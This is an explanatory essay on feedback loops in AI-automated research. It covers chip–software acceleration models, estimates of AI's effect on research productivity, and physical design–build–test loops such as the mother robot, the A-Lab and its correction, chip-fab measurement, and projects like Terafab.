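Chips and software improve each other, so looking at either loop alone may underestimate both. Better software gives chip companies more capable AI to do research, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors connected in this way, along with an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output funds more research.

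In models of this type, each link has a strength, the percentage by which one technology's progress speeds up when another improves by 1%. Suppose software's effect on its own progress is 0.8 and that of chips on theirs is 0.6. Either would fizzle out alone, because both numbers are below 1. If each also affects the other with a strength of 0.4, the strength of the whole system is

½ × (0.8 + 0.6 + √((0.8 − 0.6)² + 4 × 0.4 × 0.4)) ≈ 1.11,

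and the two accelerate together. With cross-links of only 0.1, the result is 0.84 and they don't. (The formula gives the largest eigenvalue of the table of links.) Burtsev finds that the same can happen between organisations. Several laboratories, none of which could sustain acceleration alone, may do so together if their improvements spread. That could matter in the chip industry, where different companies often write the design software, design the chip, manufacture it and train the AI.

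Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors was automated. They found that bottlenecks did not overturn this result if task automation advanced fast enough.

The small share of automation outside software suggests that chip research could contribute without being close to fully automated. But Ord's argument about delay applies especially strongly to chips. Six years is only enough time for about two and a half cycles as long as Jalapeño's, and an explosion needs far more than that. If one did occur on this timetable, nearly all the cycles would have to come from software, with chips adding a few large steps.

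Recent trends also suggest that software would dominate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, each year, better chips multiply the computing power a given sum can buy by about 1.5, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have the same effect as tripling the hardware. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11. Better chips account for only about a sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If AI made chips improve twice as fast, their annual factor would rise to 1.5², or 2.25, and the total would rise from about 11 to about 17. The same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, note that friction usually stops this kind of growth in any finite system long before a singularity, and that nobody knows when it would do so in AI research.

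### The feedback measured so far

The most direct attempt to check whether AI research has passed the threshold concerns software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

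- the return to research, or how fast algorithms have improved relative to research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional increase in research effort that one extra index point brings, which nobody has measured directly;
- the number of index points gained from each proportional increase in efficiency, about 6.5.

The threshold for the unknown number is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per point.

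To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

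Engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would only strengthen the conclusion. The gain for research as a whole should be lower still, because engineering is only part of it. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive. But an average over two models can't show the gain from the latest point, and the estimate of research returns relies on data from before AI agents did much of the coding. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out passing the threshold soon.

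Their calculation excludes hardware, which they leave for future work. The same method gives a crude estimate for chips if the historical return of about 5 replaces the return of 1. The threshold then falls to 1 ÷ (5 × 6.5), or about 3% more chip research per index point. If AI raised the productivity of chip designers' thinking by the same 9% per point, the loop would exceed the threshold as long as thinking made up more than about a third of the research effort.

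That result fits Forethought's view that the chip loop is somewhat more likely than the software loop to accelerate by itself, but it is very weak evidence. Nobody has published a comparable survey of chip engineers, and the return of 5 comes from decades in which every input grew together. Passing the threshold also wouldn't shorten the chip loop's long delays.

### What a serving chip gives back to its designer

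Jalapeño only serves models, so how much its improvements help the designer depends mainly on how its owner uses the computing power it saves.

Suppose an AI company has 100 megawatts of electricity and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and training. AI-designed circuits then make the serving chips 5% more efficient. The company can now serve the same customers with 57.1 megawatts and use the other 2.9 to give research and training 7% more power. The electricity figures and the 5% are invented, and 5% for a whole chip looks optimistic because the savings of about 10% were in only two kinds of arithmetic unit. To use the extra power, the company would also need chips that can train models, perhaps ones that Jalapeño had replaced in serving.

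By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 7% more training computation would add a little under half a point to the index and make researchers about 4% more productive. Making the training chips 5% more efficient would have provided only 5% more computation for research. The serving chip does better in this example because serving uses more of the electricity, so improving a serving chip isn't necessarily the weaker route.

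The 7% is close to a best case because it assumes that the new chips do all the serving and that the company puts all the savings into research. If the chips handle a tenth of the serving, the gain to research is about 0.7%. If the company uses the savings to attract more customers, research benefits only later, through extra revenue, as in OpenAI's flywheel.

Some research also runs directly on inference chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and experiments used the rest. They found no public data on how much of any company's research budget goes to running AI researchers. The amount is evidently rising, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An AI that designs chips also spends much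 of its time generating and revising code, which is the kind of work inference chips do.

As with Redwood, though, a more efficient chip lets the designer do more work without improving its judgement. In the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 candidate designs by an imperfect score, scoring 50% more candidates would improve the chosen design by less than 4%. The designer could gain more by using the extra computation to run longer simulations or to train a better scorer on measurements from real chips.

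## What closing the loop through the physical world requires

A company that wants to train its scorer on real chips needs measurements first, and owning a factory doesn't guarantee useful ones. A built design improves the next one only if six requirements are met, and the loop fails differently without each of them:

1. Something has to make the design. If nothing does, the scorer's errors stay hidden however many candidates the system generates.
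2. Instruments have to sense the result reliably. If they don't, the system records false successes and builds on them.
3. Someone or something has to trace the result to a cause. Otherwise the system learns that a design failed but not what to change.
4. The system has to store the lesson in a form that later designs can use. Otherwise every project starts from the same place.
5. The system has to revise its own method. Otherwise its designs improve, but finding each new one takes as much work as before.
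6. The owner has to afford enough trials. A loop that turns three or four times a year may learn too little to justify its cost.

### A robot that built and tested robots

Around 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had a computer evolve the bodies and controllers of simple moving robots. According to *Toward Growing Robots*, a 3D printer made the parts, but people still had to assemble them, add motors and load the programs.

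Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, automated the assembly too. Their "mother robot" was an industrial arm with a gripper and a supply of hot glue. It built small robots from two kinds of cube, one with a motor and battery and one of plain wood. It carried each robot to a test area and started the motors by radio, and an overhead camera measured how far the robot moved in a few seconds. A genetic algorithm like Thompson's then used these results to produce the next generation.

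Each design was a list of assembly steps, so the arm could carry it out directly. Software first rejected designs that would topple, jam or weigh too much for the gripper. It rejected about 19% of random changes to one-cube designs and 55% of changes to three-cube designs. However, no simulation predicted how a robot would move.

Brodbeck and colleagues ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. The speeds below are averages for the best three robots in a generation.

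| Experiment | Ground | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Hard | 1.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| 1b | Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 123% |
| 1c | Carpet | 3.1 | 6.2 | 100% |
| 1d | Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 139% |
| 2 | Soft foam | 5.0 | 7.2 | 44% |

About 96% of the builds succeeded. The measurements were noisy enough that a design carried unchanged into the next generation could score differently, but speed clearly rose in all five experiments. People still had to take the robots apart and clean off the glue.

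The arm's abilities limited which designs it could test. In the last experiment, people steadied robots that would have fallen over during assembly, and the search was still finding successful new shapes in the tenth generation. Brodbeck and colleagues also generated 1.25 million random designs in software and calculated an effective number of body types. That number was 8.9 with all the arm's limits in place, 23.2 if robots could be unstable during assembly, and 35.6 with no limits. A chip factory's layout rules similarly restrict what an AI can learn from the chips made there.

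The mother robot met the first two requirements almost completely, but it didn't revise its method. People chose the cubes, the measure of success and the search algorithm, and they changed the procedure between experiments. For the last experiment, they made the search add or remove cubes more often and started it with good designs from earlier runs. Those stored designs probably explain much of the higher starting speed, 5.0 cm/s compared with 2.8 cm/s on the same kind of ground. But after 500 robots, the algorithm itself was no better at finding fast ones.

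### What weak measurement does to a loop

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how its robots mix ingredients, heat them, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scattered by a crystal produce peaks at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. Software compares these peaks with calculated patterns to estimate what the powder contains. If less than half of the powder is the target compound, an algorithm may propose another recipe.

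The paper originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In 2024, the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also objected that in the predicted crystals each element had its own positions, whereas in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. This disordered version was often an already known compound. The two versions can be hard to tell apart because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally.

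In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes, and the other four were inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The current count is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. The A-Lab was therefore fairly good at making its targets, but the evidence for calling its products discoveries was poor.

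An instrument's errors matter more as a search moves to harder problems. Suppose an instrument detects 95% of real successes and records 5% of failures as successes (invented figures). If 30% of recipes work, which is about the share in the A-Lab, then 11% of the recorded successes are false. If only 3% work, 63% are false, even though the instrument is just as accurate.

False results can also keep being cited after they are corrected. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, as does *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, from January. Both may have gone to press too early to include the correction. But the A-Lab's recipe models were trained on published syntheses, so an error in the literature could end up in the next automated laboratory's training data.

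### From a bad result to a usable lesson

The A-Lab did better at learning from failed recipes. Its algorithm assumes that solid ingredients usually react two at a time and infers from the X-ray results which pairs reacted. For one target, a calcium iron phosphate, the first route produced intermediate compounds that had little energy left to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found a route that left almost ten times as much, and the yield rose by about 70%.

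The A-Lab stored 88 such reactions. Because the same pair can appear in many recipes, the software could predict the outcome of some recipes without trying them, which cut the number worth testing by up to 80%. These stored reactions were much easier to reuse than the 1,800 bits that described Thompson's circuit. But 30 of the 36 confirmed successes came from recipes based on the published literature, so most of the useful feedback came from chemists' earlier work.

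The algorithm could address only the causes of failure that its designers had equipped it to handle. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 had slow reactions. Chemists usually deal with these by heating the powder longer or hotter, or by grinding it again partway through, but the algorithm couldn't choose those steps. When Szymanski and colleagues reground the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. They attributed three other failures to errors in the calculations that had predicted the targets would be stable. Those failures called for correcting the database rather than changing the recipe.

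### What a chip factory already measures

Chip factories have good instruments. As a wafer moves through production, machines measure film thickness, line width and the alignment of each layer with the one below, and detect particles and other defects. They usually check only a sample of wafers at each step. Later, probes measure transistors and wires in small test structures between the chips. Other probes test each chip before a saw cuts the wafer apart.

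Factories also use some of these measurements automatically. If lines come out too wide, a control program adjusts the exposure for the next batch to correct a fraction of the error. With a fraction of 0.4, an error with a constant cause shrinks to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of its original size after five batches. This loop runs through hardware and needs no AI, but its correction rule stays the same until an engineer changes it.

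The data needed to trace a fault often belong to different companies. A contract chip manufacturer normally keeps its detailed process data confidential because they reveal how well its factory works. Its customer gets the process design kit and usually the results from test structures on its own wafers. The customer also knows what each circuit was supposed to do and how the finished chip performed. Companies that design and manufacture their own chips, such as Intel, can more easily combine the process, design and performance data.

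Suppose the smaller multiplier runs 5% slower than predicted. The design kit's model of crowded wires might be wrong, or the wires on that wafer might have come out 5% narrower and 5% thinner than intended. A wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its width times its thickness, so it would rise by 1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.95), or about 11%. If wires cause half of the circuit's delay and their capacitance hardly changes, the added resistance would slow the circuit by more than 5%. An AI needs the factory's measurements to tell these two causes apart. With only the chip's speed, it might space out the wires in every later design to correct a fault in one batch.

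### Whether the method itself improves

The requirement that the system revise its own method has the least evidence behind it. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, review how robots learn from physical experience. They don't cover the automatic design of robot bodies, so the mother robot falls outside their scope. They arrange the claims that researchers make on a ladder and use the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp:

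| Claim | What it means for the arm | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural improvement | It misses less often | The arm before and after, on the same test |
| Later-learning benefit | Its saved data or skills help another robot learn | Matched learners, with and without the saved material |
| Procedure improvement | A new rule for choosing what to practise teaches better | Matched learners, taught under the old and new rules |
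| First link of recursion | Experience of past repairs helps the improver write better rules | The improver before and after that experience, on new failures |
| Second link of recursion | The better improver produces a still better version of itself | The new version against its parent, and against a version made without the acquired knowledge |

Properly controlled experiments on real robots support the first three claims, although they test only single components of the procedure for the third. Luo and colleagues found no physical study that isolated a gain for either of the two links of recursion. They list 15 robot systems whose developers describe them as recursively self-improving, and none establishes either link.

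A system called HARBOR comes fairly close. It used its accumulated experience to redesign the training reward for a simulated stacking task in 30 minutes instead of four hours. But it had worked on the same task before, and its performance wasn't compared with a version whose memory was frozen. Another system, PhysEvo, revises its own diagnostic tools, and a real robot arm succeeded in 21 of 25 trials while the system was revising its skills. Nobody has yet run PhysEvo with those tools frozen, so we don't know whether revising them helped.

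Software experiments have produced some evidence for the second link because their trials take few resources. In HyperAgents, an AI designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score was 0.372 when it could revise the part that made improvements and 0.213 when that part stayed fixed, over five runs each. In a different system, however, an evolved agent put in charge of further improvement scored 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed version. Luo and colleagues report that the system's developers called this result inconclusive.

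The review also gives four conditions for a gain to carry forward. First, feedback has to address something the learner still lacks. In one comparison, two robot controllers succeeded equally often, but one collected more valuable data because its data covered more recoveries from mistakes. Second, the part that receives a change has to be able to use it. An AI that learns to avoid crowded wires gains nothing if its layout software can't space them out. Third, the gain has to survive later changes in the task, the hardware or the system's own behaviour. In one study, a saved program for judging success was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed. Finally, further practice has to remain safe and affordable.

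Luo and colleagues propose a two-round test for the two links. Let I₀ be an improver before it learns from a set of repairs, and I₁ the same improver afterwards. Researchers give both the same new failures, and each writes a procedure for teaching robots. If J is the success of robots taught by an improver's procedure, the first link requires

J(I₁) > J(I₀).

In the second round, I₁ studies another set of repairs and proposes a revised version of itself, I₂. The researchers also produce a control version, C, by revising I₁ from the same repairs but withholding what it had learned earlier. The second link requires

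J(I₂) > J(I₁) and J(I₂) > J(C).

The first of these conditions rules out a revision that changes nothing. The second rules out a revision that I₁ could have made equally well without its earlier lessons. The versions must be tested with equal resources on unfamiliar problems, as in the earlier comparison with and without memory. The improver must also be unable to alter the check that decides whether a robot succeeded.

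If simulation first narrows the choice to one procedure per improver, the test needs four trained robots. At 300 trials each, as in one of the reviewed studies, that is about 1,200 physical trials, not counting final evaluation or repeats. The control is also harder to create if the improver keeps its knowledge in a neural network's weights, because restoring the old weights changes the rest of the improver too. Knowledge kept in notes, code or a separate memory is easier to withhold.

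### What a trial costs

The time a trial takes varies widely. Testing a circuit on Thompson's FPGA took five seconds. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and another automated laboratory can make and measure an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day. In robotics, computation can take longer than movement. Luo and colleagues cite tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a humanoid robot in which deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt to handle an object took over an hour.

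Chips are among the slower kinds of hardware to make. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, said a finished wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. Factories build a chip one patterned layer at a time. If a chip has 80 layers and each takes 1.2 days, the wafer takes 96 days, which allows fewer than four successive rounds a year.

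Much of that time is spent waiting for machines. If waiting takes up 60% of the 96 days, a factory with no queues could finish in about 38 days, but it would have to keep expensive machines idle. Better scheduling could not cut the time much further, because the rest is spent on processing.

Engineers can get some answers sooner by making only part of a chip. To measure crowded wires, they may need only the wiring layers, with no transistors underneath. Ten layers at 1.2 days each would take 12 days, so they could run about 30 rounds a year. Such a test could supply the missing number in the wire model, though it wouldn't show whether the whole multiplier works at full speed. A designer that chooses its experiments well can therefore learn much faster than it would by waiting for complete chips.

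Luo and colleagues' test would still be slow if it used complete chips. The competing designs could share wafers, but the test would need at least three rounds of manufacturing in sequence, one to give the designers their first results to learn from and one to test each link. At 96 days each, three rounds would take more than nine months, even if every designer learned all it needed from a single round.

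### Putting the steps on one site

Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, aims to shorten the physical part of the loop. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that the plan announced in March 2026 would put equipment for logic chips, memory, packaging, testing and mask-making in one building in Austin. Musk said engineers could make a chip, test it, revise the masks and repeat without shipping wafers between sites.

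*Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a project that existed mainly on paper at the time. Jacobs notes that logic, memory and packaging have different manufacturing steps and economics, and cites analyst Stacy Rasgon's point that the industry often handles them in separate plants.

By October, SpaceX planned to make the first test chip at a research factory in Austin and to put the main plant in Gibbons Creek, Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). The project will use Intel's 14A manufacturing process. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* gives May or June 2027 as the target for a working test chip and the third quarter of 2028 for volume production. Musk said these dates had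 "big error bars".

The test chip will contain SRAM, a fast kind of memory that manufacturers often use to refine a new process. Its cells form a regular grid, so engineers can use a faulty cell's address to work out where to look for the defect. According to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026), Musk said the test chip's purpose is to find out whether the factory can produce any chip at all. He expects the project to need at least tens of billions of dollars of equipment by the start of 2028.

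A single site would probably save less time than Musk's description suggests. If shipping and handovers between companies add two weeks to a 14-week production time, removing them makes each round only about 14% faster. Access to data might matter more, because the same owner could compare the factory's measurements with the chip's performance. How much Terafab gains from this access may depend on its agreement with Intel. The Standard reports that the companies haven't explained how they will work together. Musk's description of the loop also leaves open whether people or AI would diagnose the faults and revise the designs.

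Claims about a single site can also leave out the slowest step. Etched (2026), a company that makes inference chips, says it has put "design, validation, and production under one roof". Its San Jose headquarters has a prototype laboratory, a test house and a data centre. But its chips use a TSMC manufacturing process, and it has set up a separate factory in Taiwan. Its engineers may be able to test and revise complete systems quickly, but they still have to wait for TSMC's wafers.

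### Machines that build from code

Atomic Machines, a San Francisco Bay Area startup, claims to have automated more of the loop, though not for computer chips. Popa (2026) reports in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* that the company has raised $250 million for a system that builds tiny machines directly from code. On its page *The Matter Compiler*, the company says the system "designs, builds, measures" and learns with every build.

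The founder, Jeff Holden, said in posts on X that instruments check each part after every manufacturing operation, and that it moves on only if it meets its specification. Holden (2026) also said the AI adapts to errors and runs its own experiments on the hardware, which produce training data for designing later devices. If this is accurate, the system meets most of the six requirements. But his posts don't show that it revises its own method of learning, and people reportedly still move parts between its machines.

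Atomic Machines' first product is an electrical switch for data centres, which the company says opens in 50 microseconds. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* notes that the company supplied nearly all the technical details and that the outlet had seen no independent test data. The smallest features are a few microns across, roughly a hundred times larger than the finest wires on an advanced chip. The system could therefore make parts for AI data centres, but not their processors.

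*ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes another machine, closer to chipmaking, that deposits extremely thin layers of material only where researchers want them. ATLANT 3D says the machine can work with more than 450 types of material. The company wants AI to suggest a material, the machine to make a sample and researchers to test it, with the results guiding the next suggestion. The machine isn't meant for mass production, so a promising material would still have to work in an ordinary chip factory.
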